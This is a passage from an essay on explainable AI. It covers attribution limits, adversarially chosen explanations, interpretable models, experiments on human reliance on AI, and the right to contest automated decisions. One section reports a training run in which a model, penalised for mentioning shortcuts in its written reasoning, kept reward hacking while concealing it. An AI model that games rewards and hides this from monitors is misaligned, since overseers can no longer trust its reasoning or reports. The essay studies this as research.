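Suppose a model scores loan applicants using only their number of credit cards. The average score is 50 and an applicant with three cards scores 60, so the attribution for cards must be +10. Two different models could fit these figures, one in which the score keeps rising up to five cards and another in which it peaks at two and is already falling at three. The attribution is +10 in both, so the applicant can't use it to determine whether a fourth card would raise or lower the score.

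Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader as someone who has to decide between two such possibilities after seeing only the attribution. Call the chance of correctly recognising a rising model the specificity and the chance of correctly recognising a falling one the sensitivity, each taken for the least favourable model. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1 .$$

Tossing a coin and ignoring the explanation also gives a sum of 1. The result applies only to classes of models flexible enough to include both kinds, such as neural networks. It does not cover purely additive formulas with fixed slopes, where the attributions work well, or the benefits office, whose inputs have only two values.

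A worst case may be rare, so the researchers also looked at averages. In a family of very simple curves, the attribution had the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested, on 20 cases per network, whether each method could tell if raising an input would raise the output and if the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was near chance. The networks were small, and the questions concerned small changes, which suits gradients. The experiments are still more worrying than the theorem for anyone who wants to know what to change, because nobody designed the networks to make the methods fail.

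Bilodeau and colleagues' remedy is to run the model many times with different inputs. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would show, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a model responds to any of ten inputs, if the output never changes faster than the inputs do. The owner of a model can easily do this, but an applicant who gets one letter cannot.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains models so that different explanation methods agree more, which lets developers control the amount of disagreement. Methods that agree can still share an error, so this does not replace testing. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete all at once. If late reports and address changes nearly always occurred together, two training runs might produce equally accurate models,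 one relying on the reports and the other on the addresses. A faithful ranking would then differ between the two models, and the way to avoid that is to leave the two inputs unranked. An explanation of the office's current model can still be true, but the office shouldn't treat the ranking as a finding about what goes with fraud, because next year's model may reverse it.

### When the explainer has something to lose

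*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) adds the explainer's motives to the technical obstacles described so far. A developer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that has refused a loan would prefer one that gives the applicant nothing to contest. Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for its output, so the bank can choose among many defensible explanations. An outsider cannot show that the bank chose wrongly, and one with enough access to check would do better to test the model directly. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are trivial or harmful in such disputes.

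The premise about motives fits some deployers better than others. Bordt and colleagues count medical diagnosis as partly cooperative, and they accept that an explainer who deals repeatedly with the same people has a reason to tell the truth. A benefits office sends thousands of letters, and a welfare adviser who sees many of them can compare them. But a claimant cannot tell from a single letter whether the premise fits the office that sent it.

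Their evidence for the range of choice is good. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. Fewer than half of those that worked for one model also worked for another, even where both models had reached the same decision. Shapley values also depend on the comparison population. Suppose 80% of the office's claimants file late, 10% change address repeatedly, and the two facts are unrelated. Against this population, the claimant's Shapley values are 0.73 for late reports and 3.33 for address changes, compared with 3.5 and 2.5 when measured from a clean file. The office can therefore name either fact as the main one without saying anything false or changing the model.

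An explanation can still give true reasons for the model's output. "How much did each input contribute?" has many answers because the question is incomplete, but "Would the office have flagged her without the address changes?" has only one, which is no. A law could specify the question and the comparison population. That would remove much of the office's discretion, but the office could still choose between equally accurate models. It could also choose which true answers to give. An office that fears complaints from people who have fled violent homes might tell the claimant that filing on time would have cleared her, which is true of the model, and leave out that a stable address would have cleared her too.

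A regulator who can query the model has little need for the office's own explanation. Bordt and colleagues reach the same advice as Bilodeau and colleagues, but by a different route. Testers have limited time, though, and a model with thirty inputs has 435 pairs of inputs that might interact. An explanation can suggest which pairs to test first, as long as the tester also checks others. The claimant can't query the model, so she gets either an explanation selected by her opponent or none. She would be better off if she, or someone acting for her, could choose the questions.

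Apart from selection among true explanations, Chen and Storchan warn that people can deliberately manipulate feature attributions to mislead.

### Whether written rationales can be trusted

The same kind of test applies to a language model's written rationale. Suppose a caseworker adds a note to the file saying the claimant is probably lying, asks the model again, and the verdict moves from low risk to high. If the new rationale mentions only late reports, it has left out what changed the verdict. Rereading the rationale would not reveal the omission, because it may still be a good argument.

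Recent models also write out reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that shows how this text can become less useful for that purpose. The run accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning the training reward without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the checks but doesn't solve the problem. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

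Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, the model took about four times as many shortcuts without mentioning them at the end of the run as at the start. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on the text caused the fall. Cheng adds that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on a benchmark of how far a model can control its written reasoning. A reader can infer less from what the reasoning leaves out when a model has more of this control.

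This was a single small run that Google did not use for any product, and it concerned reasoning about tasks rather than letters to the public. Still, the same problem could arise wherever rationales are graded. If the benefits office penalised every rationale that mentioned a claimant's nationality, the model might stop using nationality, or it might only stop mentioning it. The office could find out which by changing the nationality on a sample of files and comparing the verdicts. In the run, the reasoning omitted about one shortcut in nine even before the penalty had any effect.

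### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Rudin would avoid these problems by using inherently interpretable models instead of opaque ones for high-stakes decisions. The main argument is that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and that person doesn't know it. An inherently interpretable model's explanation is its own calculation, so the two can't differ.

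This argument works against explanations that imitate a whole model, but not against narrower statements. "Without the address changes you would have scored 2" is exactly true of the benefits office's model, though it describes only a small part of it. But such a statement can be too narrow to be useful. Rudin shows an image classifier's saliency maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph of a dog, and they look nearly identical. Both maps may correctly locate the important pixels, but neither explains why the network scores "husky" higher.

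An interpretable model also lets people combine its output with facts it leaves out. A judge who can see that a risk score omits the seriousness of the current charge knows to consider that seriousness separately. Rudin therefore suggests banning black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker rule would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

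The usual reply is that opaque models are more accurate. Krishna and colleagues say that complex models often are, but their own experiments give Rudin some support. On the court records, a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum, was right 84% of the time, the same as the neural network. On the credit data it was right 74% of the time, against 70% for the neural network and 75% for the best of the four models. Rudin reports a similar result from a project to predict electrical failures in New York City, where the algorithms differed by at most 1% on fixed data and the larger gains came from interpreting the models and correcting the data.

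Rudin also argues on theoretical grounds that if the data allow many nearly equally good models, at least one of them is probably simple. Having many such models makes rankings of inputs unstable, but it would also make readable models easier to find. However, a simple model is not guaranteed to exist, and finding one can take heavy computation and expert time. A 1% difference in accuracy may also matter, since it could mean 1,000 more errors over 100,000 screening scans.

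These results come mostly from tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Individual pixels have no such meaning, so for images Rudin describes a network that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts from its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known examples. The network uses these comparisons to calculate its answer, and it was about as accurate as the networks it was built from. The viewer can see which parts the network matched, but the network also learned what counts as similar, and that part of the calculation remains hard to read.

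The case for readable models is weaker for text. The news articles that Krishna and colleagues used had a vocabulary of more than 95,000 words. A short list of rules about words might separate sport from business, but it could hardly decide whether a true statistic misleads. Rudin's argument dates from 2018, before large language models took over such work, and does not offer a readable substitute for them. Afroogh and colleagues would rely instead on verification, in which qualified experts systematically check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes. This can show how often the system is right, but not why it gave a particular answer.

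Finally, a readable model can still rest on bad data. Reading a model does expose some faults. Rudin cites a neural network for chest X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable", which appeared on images from one type of equipment, and anyone who could read the model would have noticed. But a short table of points that predicted health costs would have disadvantaged Black patients much as the commercial algorithm did, and every line might have looked reasonable. The benefits office's formula has the same weakness. If inspectors used to visit mainly people who moved often, they would have found more fraud among them, and training on those records could add points for address changes. The claimant could read the formula and check her score by hand, but she would need the inspection records to find out where the points came from.

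## Usefulness: what people ask of explanations and whether these improve decisions

An explanation can describe a model accurately without answering the question people have. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews social science research on how people explain things to one another. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of a particular alternative, which Miller calls the foil. They rarely expect a complete list of causes, and a statistical pattern seldom satisfies them unless they also learn what causes it.

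The claimant might ask why the office is investigating her when her neighbour also files late. The answer is that she has moved house and her neighbour has not. But she might mean to ask why the office did not phone her instead of investigating. That depends on the office's procedures, which cannot be learned by explaining the model.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) warns against equating counterfactual explanations with contrastive ones, though counterfactuals seem to fit such questions. A doctor who asks why a system suggests one treatment rather than another wants a comparison of the two. A counterfactual might only report that the system would have suggested the other treatment for a patient ten years younger, which doesn't help much. The difference mostly disappears when there are only two possible outputs,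 as at the benefits office.

### What designers and affected people asked

To build the question bank described earlier, Liao, Gruen and Sarah Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, first listed the questions that existing methods could answer, along with some about data, output and performance, and sorted them into nine categories. Then they asked designers at IBM what users wanted to know. Of the 170 user questions that came up, 124 fitted the categories, 22 concerned one particular product, and 24 fitted neither group.

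The interviews also showed why users ask for explanations. People who manage deliveries wanted to know why the system expected one to be late, because they can do nothing about a storm but may be able to fix a smaller problem with a phone call. A designer of a tool for doctors said they disliked explanations that amounted to "this is how I do it, take it or leave it".

These are designers' reports about users, most of them professionals. For *Information That Matters*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 people in German, including both people whom such systems might judge and people who might have to work with them. Half, mostly job-seekers and job counsellors, considered the AMS algorithm, which a company built for Austria's public employment service to predict job-seekers' chances of finding work. It never went live. The other half, mostly retired people and care workers,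 considered a wristband that raises an alarm when an older person falls.

Each participant had to vote on whether to adopt the system, as if in a referendum. They could ask anything for 15 minutes, and a researcher answered aloud from prepared material. They then received a shortened version of the question bank and had another 15 minutes.

Participants asked the most questions, 187, about the system's specifications, such as its inputs and limitations, but many of these came up only after they had seen the question bank. They asked 89 questions about how people would use the system, 69 about its context, 43 about data and 18 about the system's purpose. Another 28 were about how it would fit into the organisation, including who could see the data and how anyone could correct a mistake. One job-seeker asked whether there was a right of appeal.

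The AMS algorithm is a logistic regression, so its calculation is fairly easy to describe. Describing it could lead people to object. One counsellor asked what the input "regional labour market" meant and, on hearing that it partly stood in for where a person lives, called it "quite discriminatory".

After receiving the answers, nine participants felt more confident in their vote, but only four said they understood the system better and six said they understood it less. Feeling less sure can be a sign of learning, as it was for one participant who realised only while talking how much was unclear. The sample is small and comes from one region. The participants were also judging a system in general, whereas someone with a letter from the benefits office would presumably ask more about their own case.

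*Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) matches explanation methods to audiences, recommending counterfactuals for decision subjects and reserving feature attributions for developers and auditors. Even together, the two methods leave out most of what the claimant needs from an explanation.

| The claimant's question | Feature attribution | Counterfactual | What else would answer it |
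| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which facts raised my score? | yes | partly | |
| What would have cleared me? | no | yes | |
| Where did the past cases come from? | no | no | inspection records |
| How often is a flag wrong? | no | no | results of past investigations |
| Why does the office use a score? | no | no | the office's stated purpose |
| Who decided to investigate me? | no | no | an official's name and role |
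| How do I object? | no | no | the appeal procedure |

The last five questions need no explanation method, and the office could answer most of them on one printed page. The error rate is harder to provide because an office that investigates only the people it flags can count how many of them were innocent, but cannot tell how much fraud it missed.

### Trust can rise while accuracy falls

Explanations that answer people's questions do not necessarily improve their decisions. Researchers assess the effect on decisions by measuring understanding, trust, reliance and accuracy, which are easy to confuse. People understand a model if they can predict what it will do with a new case. Trust is their attitude towards the model, which experimenters usually measure by asking for a rating. Reliance is how they act on the model's advice, and it is appropriate when they follow advice that is right and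 override advice that is wrong. Accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct.

Suppose a caseworker reviews 20 files, each with an AI's verdict of "fraud" or "no fraud", and the AI is right on 14. She later reviews 20 similar files where the AI also explains its verdicts.

| | Follows the AI where it is right (14 files) | Follows the AI where it is wrong (6 files) | Correct decisions |
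| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without explanations | 11 | 1 | 16 of 20 |
| With explanations | 13 | 4 | 15 of 20 |

With explanations she follows the AI 17 times instead of 12, and she would probably say that she trusts it more. She gains two files on which she would have overridden a correct verdict and loses three on which she would have caught a mistake. If $a$ is the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its correct verdicts that she follows and $q$ the share of its wrong verdicts that she follows, then

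$$\text{accuracy} = a\,r + (1-a)(1-q).$$

An explanation that raises both $r$ and $q$ can therefore help or harm, depending on how accurate the AI is. If this AI had been right 95% of the time and the caseworker had behaved the same way, the explanation would have raised her accuracy from 79% to 90%. An experimenter might then report that explanations improve decisions, although the caseworker could have reached 95% by accepting every verdict.

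*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) criticises the usual definition of appropriate reliance because it depends on luck. Two loan applicants may have identical files and get the same prediction, but only one repays. By that definition, relying on the AI was appropriate for one applicant and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to ask whether the decision-maker followed whichever was more likely to be right, their own judgement or the AI's, given what they could know at the time.

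Relying on an AI exactly when it is right doesn't guarantee good decisions either. In another of their examples, an AI that sorts images into 1,000 categories is right only 10% of the time, but two people can always tell when it is right. Both accept its correct answers and otherwise decide for themselves. One is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, so with the AI's help they reach 82% and 55%.

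Measuring accuracy or appropriate reliance requires a known right answer. The vaccine post has none, so an experimenter can measure only how often participants agree with the panel that labelled it.

### What the experiments found

Most researchers who propose an explanation method do not test it on people. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a database. Only 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested a test with people, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. The true share is probably higher, because the search looked for phrases such as "user evaluation" and would have missed an abstract that mentioned only a "user study". An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers from leading conferences tested a method on users. Some of the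 tests did little more than ask participants whether they found the output explainable.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports the results as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the spread in the results. People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI ($g = -0.23$). Explanations made no significant difference to either result.

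Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both ($g = 0.46$), but when the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone ($g = -0.54$). Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, saw both patterns with AI that was right 73% of the time. On photographs of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, still below its 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, explanations will help less as models improve.

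Cabrera and colleagues also told some participants which kinds of case the AI tended to handle well or badly, and found that this can raise accuracy. Schmude's participants had asked for this kind of information about errors, and providing it does not require explaining how the model reached a particular output.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses the same pool of studies and gives more reason for optimism about explanations. The typical participant worked through about 30 cases without ever learning which answers were right. In studies with explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.31$). In studies with both explanations and feedback, they did better ($g = 0.30$), though the uncertainty range includes zero. None of the studies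 varied the feedback experimentally, so other differences between them might account for the gap.

If feedback is the reason, that is a problem for contested judgements, because often no later event shows which answer was right, whether about a jailed defendant or the vaccine post.

More recent experiments show the same general pattern. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants were right 37.0% of the time on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages. The experimenters had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done far better to accept all its answers. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations from a language model made people follow the AI more often. Much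 of the increase came in cases where the AI was wrong, and overall accuracy did not change significantly.

*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) found that experts in a manufacturing setting who saw a heatmap, an overlay like a saliency map, had a median error rate five times lower than those who saw only the AI's prediction. The heatmap probably helped by showing them where to look, so they could judge the spot for themselves.

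Incorrect explanations can also do harm when the AI's answer is correct. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t be Fooled*, had 160 people work on a classification task with an AI. When correct advice came with an incorrect explanation, participants picked up faulty ways of reasoning and did worse when they later worked alone. A caseworker who reads for months that frequent moves suggest fraud may still believe it after the office stops using the system. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that experiments of this kind compared correct explanations with deliberately misleading ones. Real explanations are often partly wrong, and it is less clear how much harm those do.

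### Whether the explanation lets someone check the answer

Fok and Weld argue that the results are mixed because an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer.

Their ideal example is a maze. The AI's answer is that there is a way through, and it highlights the route. Finding a route can take a long search, but anyone can trace the highlighted one in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. A person can therefore accept the good answers and solve only the mazes where the AI failed, so even an AI less accurate than the person can help.

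The check can show that a route exists but not that none does, because a faulty route doesn't rule out others. Its usefulness also depends on the question. If the task is to say which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them helps little, since the person would still have to search for the other two. Fok and Weld expect that showing the shortest route to each exit would help.

The claimant's score of 6 is made up of 3.5 points for late reports and 2.5 for address changes. The caseworker can confirm that both facts are on file and that the numbers add up, but she cannot tell from this whether the claimant hid income. A score for future crime is even harder to check, because the outcome is not yet known and may depend on chance.

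Fok and Weld think explanations seldom expose bad decisions by revealing absurd reasons. An AI can be wrong for a reason that looks sensible, and the explanation then reassures the user. It can also be right for a bad reason, and someone who spots the bad reason may reject a correct answer.

Fok and Weld classified 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five where they judged that it did, people and AI together beat either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three the AI's answer and stated confidence had worked as well without the explanation. This is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, which could have influenced how they judged borderline cases.

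The theory makes faithfulness nearly irrelevant to a single decision. The AI may have used the argument it gives or invented it afterwards, as long as the argument leads to the right answer. That is reasonable for the caseworker, but the claimant wants to know what counted against her, and she cannot learn that from an argument the model never used, however easy it is to check.

Verification also needs agreement on what a correct answer is. Fok and Weld borrow a distinction from group psychology between "intellective" tasks, which have a demonstrably correct answer, and "judgmental" tasks, which do not. Many contested judgements contain both. A link to the official death figures lets a moderator quickly check whether the vaccine post quotes them correctly, but it doesn't settle whether leaving out the vaccination rate makes the post misleading.

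### The price of checking

People don't always check an AI's answers, even when they can. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five studies in which 731 participants solved mazes with the help of a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people who saw an explanation accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction, but on easy mazes explanations did not change how often people accepted them. Explanations reduced overreliance more when they were easier to follow, and higher pay for correct answers also reduced it.

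Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is partly a choice. People weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain. In the simplest version, checking is worthwhile when

$$(1-a)\,B > c,$$

where $1-a$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $B$ is the value of catching the error and $c$ is the cost of the check. If the AI is wrong one time in ten and a mistake takes the caseworker 90 minutes to put right, a check is worth nine minutes of her time. She will do one that takes five minutes and skip one that takes twenty.

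This account explains some of the earlier failures. In one experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation listed the calories of each ingredient. Checking the list took about as much effort as doing the task.

It also suggests remedies that leave the explanation's content unchanged. The office could link "late reports" to the dated forms, so that caseworkers can see at once whether a report arrived on time. It could also stop rewarding caseworkers for the number of files they close, because that discourages them from spending time on checks. Neither change would make fraud itself easier to see in the file.

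### Evidence for and against several hypotheses

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, goes further and would often drop the recommendation. Miller imagines two friends with good judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against that option and any alternative you raise. Most current systems resemble Bluster. People tend to fixate on a recommendation once they have seen it, and an explanation that argues only for that recommendation gives them little help in considering alternatives.

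When Miller asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they preferred, only three chose Bluster. Their preferences are weak evidence about which friend leads to better decisions. In an experiment that Miller cites, making people decide before they saw the AI's recommendation slightly reduced overreliance, but participants liked that kind of design least.

Under Miller's proposal, which he calls evaluative AI, the caseworker would start with her own hypotheses. Perhaps the claimant hid income, or perhaps she was ill. The system would then list what supports and what undermines each of them. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built a version with a measure called the weight of evidence. In its basic form, the weight that a fact $e$ lends to a hypothesis $h$ is

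$$\log \frac{P(e \mid h)}{P(e \mid \text{not } h)} .$$

If late reports are three times as common among people who hide income as among others, they have a weight of about +1.1 for the hypothesis that a person is hiding income. If a long unbroken employment record is half as common among people who hide income, it has a weight of about −0.7. These weights measure evidence for or against the hypothesis the caseworker wants to test, whereas an attribution, which can also be negative, describes how the model reached one output.

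Le and colleagues compared this design with one that gave a recommendation and one that gave only an explanation. Participants who saw the evidence for and against decided more accurately and relied on the AI less, but they were slightly more likely than those given a recommendation to go against the AI when it was right.

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that the design takes more effort, and Miller recommends it for important decisions that people make rarely and have time to think about. A platform that judges thousands of posts an hour could use it for only a few. The weights also come from the same records as the score, so they share any bias in whom the inspectors chose to visit, and an unrecorded hospital stay will add no weight to illness. But a caseworker who has illness on her list has a reason to ask the claimant for a hospital letter.

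## Contestability: what a person needs to overturn a decision

If the caseworker never thinks of illness, the claimant has to raise it herself. She can do so only if she knows that the late reports counted against her, and raising it will help her only if the office is willing to change its decision.

### Recourse and contestability

Contestability is the ability to show that a decision was wrong and have it reversed. Suppose the office tells the claimant that it would have cleared her if she had filed on time. She could file on time next year, which is recourse, or she could contest this year's flag by arguing that it is a mistake because she was in hospital when the reports were due.

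Recourse and contestation rest on opposite views of the decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, a loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would have defaulted, and changes her finances so that she gets the next loan and repays it. An applicant who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid the loan she was refused.

Recourse and contestation also require different information. Recourse depends on things a person can change, such as work experience. Huang and Grote note that the features an employer should not use, such as race or age, are mostly ones that nobody can change at will, so a single counterfactual will seldom serve both purposes. Telling a rejected applicant "one more internship would have got you an interview" may be good advice, but it also implies that the applicant is the one who has to improve.

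Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked. They distinguish evidence good enough to trigger a review from evidence good enough to overturn the decision, and ask only for the first. Freiesleben and colleagues want evidence that should lead decision-makers, by their own principles, to reverse the decision. A sign of error may justify a review without justifying a reversal, so the two papers can both be right when one finds some use for a counterfactual explanation and the other finds it insufficient.

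Huang and Grote expect an organisation to resist a challenge because it may lose trust or money by admitting an error, whereas Freiesleben and colleagues mostly assume a bank that will listen to a good argument because it wants to lend to anyone who will repay. They acknowledge that many real disputes are adversarial, but leave open who should supply the evidence and who should mediate in those cases.

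### Vredenburgh's case for a right to explanation

Vredenburgh (2022), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people are owed explanations because they need them to plan their lives and speak up for themselves. The article opens with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who is never told the charge against him or the rules of the court that condemns him, so he can neither obey the rules nor prove that he has. Vredenburgh sees a milder version of this problem in Washington, D.C., where the school system used a complex, secret model to help decide which teachers to fire, and the teachers could find nobody to explain the results.

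The argument relies on a theory of rights as limits on what powerful people and institutions may do. To justify such a limit, one has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest from a real threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that nobody could reasonably reject the burdens it imposes.

Contestability serves an interest that Vredenburgh calls informed self-advocacy, which includes being able to influence the rules, plan around them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. Planning depends on accountability, because there is little point in spending two years qualifying for a job if you can lose it to a clerical error that nobody will correct. The interest is strongest in institutions that people cannot avoid and that place some people under the authority of others, such as courts and welfare offices. Their power is legitimate only if people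 can follow the rules and challenge errors.

Vredenburgh wants organisations to explain the rules, the main reasons for them, and what people generally have to do to get a good result. Much of this explanation is justification, and it does not include a causal history of each output, so a feature attribution would be neither necessary nor sufficient.

Evidence that something went wrong may not be enough for a person to contest a decision. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skill jobs in 2012 and 2013 and was rejected for all of them. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest grade, on a personality test. Behm had bipolar disorder, and his father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence but no lawyer in the family would not have known what to make of it. They would have needed the employer's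 reasons for using the test.

An explanation simple enough for most people may be too crude to expose an error, and tailoring one to each person may cost too much. Vredenburgh proposes that organisations describe their rules in general terms and give people free access to experts who can apply the description to their case. An Australian system for detecting welfare overpayments shows that a general description can be enough. The system spread a person's yearly income evenly across the fortnights of the year. A seasonal worker might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then earn nothing and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging assigns her an income of 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to owe money for the fortnights in which she claimed. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct such mistakes without learning how the system had processed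 their own file.

### Objections to the right

Huang and Grote report an earlier objection by Grote and fellow philosopher Norbert Paulo that most people affected by an algorithm lack both the statistical literacy and the knowledge of the field needed to interpret an explanation of it. Grote and Paulo would instead have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, much as regulators do for medicines. Vredenburgh's answer, the free experts, is a good one, but it makes the right's value depend partly on having an adviser. A claimant is probably better off with an adviser and a rough description of the rules than with a perfect description and no adviser.

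Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that organisations can supply what people need. An applicant refused a mortgage because she has no long loan history may reasonably ask why loan history matters. It might indicate that someone handles credit responsibly, or it might just correlate with wealth. Her question calls for a reason, and Taylor compares asking an automated system for its reasons to asking a cloud why it rained on you. She could ask the lender instead, but lenders often keep their reasons secret. That secrecy seems to support Vredenburgh's case, because a right to explanation would require lenders to disclose their reasons.

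Taylor also argues that the right would demand far more scrutiny than bank managers or actuaries ever faced, so its benefits would have to be very large. Karlan and Kugelberg object on similar grounds. Vredenburgh accepts the comparison with human institutions but argues that it supports the right, which would also apply to opaque bureaucracies. Some laws already make employers and lenders give reasons, which suggests that the burden is bearable.

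Taylor would judge automated systems by their outcomes, which is how Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias in the health-cost algorithm. But an office whose flags are nearly always right can pass an outcome audit and still be wrong about a particular claimant. Taylor concedes that it is unclear how well information about outcomes can protect individual autonomy.

Other philosophers think self-advocacy is too narrow a foundation. Huang and Grote list Dishaw, and Grant and colleagues, among those who look for something more basic, and Seth Lazar among those who would add a further ground. According to MINT Lab's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation, in Oxford Studies in Political Philosophy*, Lazar's ground is that people must be able to know how governing power works and to challenge it if necessary. A claimant with severe dementia shows why one might want more than self-advocacy.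 She will not plan around the office's rules or argue with them, but it would be odd to conclude that the office owes nobody an account of how it treats her.

Even on Vredenburgh's view, a person can use an explanation to overturn a decision only if there is an appeals process, and whoever hears the appeal will want to know exactly what went wrong.

### Four levels of error

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish two notions of a correct decision. The normatively correct decision matches the fact $y$, such as whether the claimant committed fraud. The epistemically correct decision, $d(x)$, is the one her true features $x$ warrant. The office's actual decision, $\hat d(\tilde x)$, applies the same threshold as $d(x)$ but uses an estimated probability $\hat p$ and recorded features $\tilde x$, either of which can be wrong. It is normatively contestable when $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq y$ and epistemically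 contestable when $\hat d(\tilde x) \neq d(x)$. Two weaker levels of contestability concern other people, real or imaginary, whose features are close to hers.

| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can point to it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normative contestability | The decision does not match the fact | Facts that the model left out |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision is not what her true features warrant | Wrong input data, or disagreement among equally good models |
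| Somewhere contestability | The decision about some similar case is not what its features warrant | A counterfactual or anchor that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |
| Somewhere inaccuracy | The estimated probability for some similar case is wrong | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a sound rule of thumb |

When the recorded data are correct, an epistemically contestable decision also contains both of the weaker errors, since a person counts as similar to herself. The reverse implications do not hold. The top level is separate from these implications, because an innocent person can have a file that makes suspicion entirely reasonable.

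### Why a strange explanation does not prove the decision wrong

People often hope to expose a bad decision by finding something absurd in its explanation. Freiesleben and colleagues produced an example by training a decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of questions, on German credit data. The tree rejected an applicant who requested 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. LIME likewise gave the requested amount a positive weight. Most people would expect a request for more money to make approval less likely.

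The tree was deliberately overfitted, meaning it had learned accidental details of its training cases. It was right 68% of the time, while approving everyone would have been right about 70%. Even so, the oddity does not show that the refusal was wrong. If two requests this similar deserve the same answer, either the refusal at 1,344 or the approval at 1,382 is a mistake. The applicant will blame the refusal, but the bank can reply that it should have refused both.

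One of the paper's counterexamples shows this with simple numbers. A bank judges applicants by a single number $x$ between 0 and 1, which happens to equal their true chance of repaying. It lends when it estimates that chance at more than 0.5. But its model is badly wrong:

$$\hat p(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x < 0.5,\\ 2 - 2x & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An applicant whose chance of repaying is 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4 and is refused a loan. The counterfactual is that she would have got the loan if her chance had been 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She may complain that so small a difference should not matter, and she is right, because neither chance is good enough. But the bank was correct to refuse her, and the mistake is that it would approve an applicant at 0.26.

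At the other end of the scale, the same model refuses an applicant at 0.8, whose estimate is also 0.4, and would have approved her at 0.74. This refusal is wrong. Both applicants learn that a change of 0.06 would have led to approval, but they cannot tell from this alone which of them the bank has wronged.

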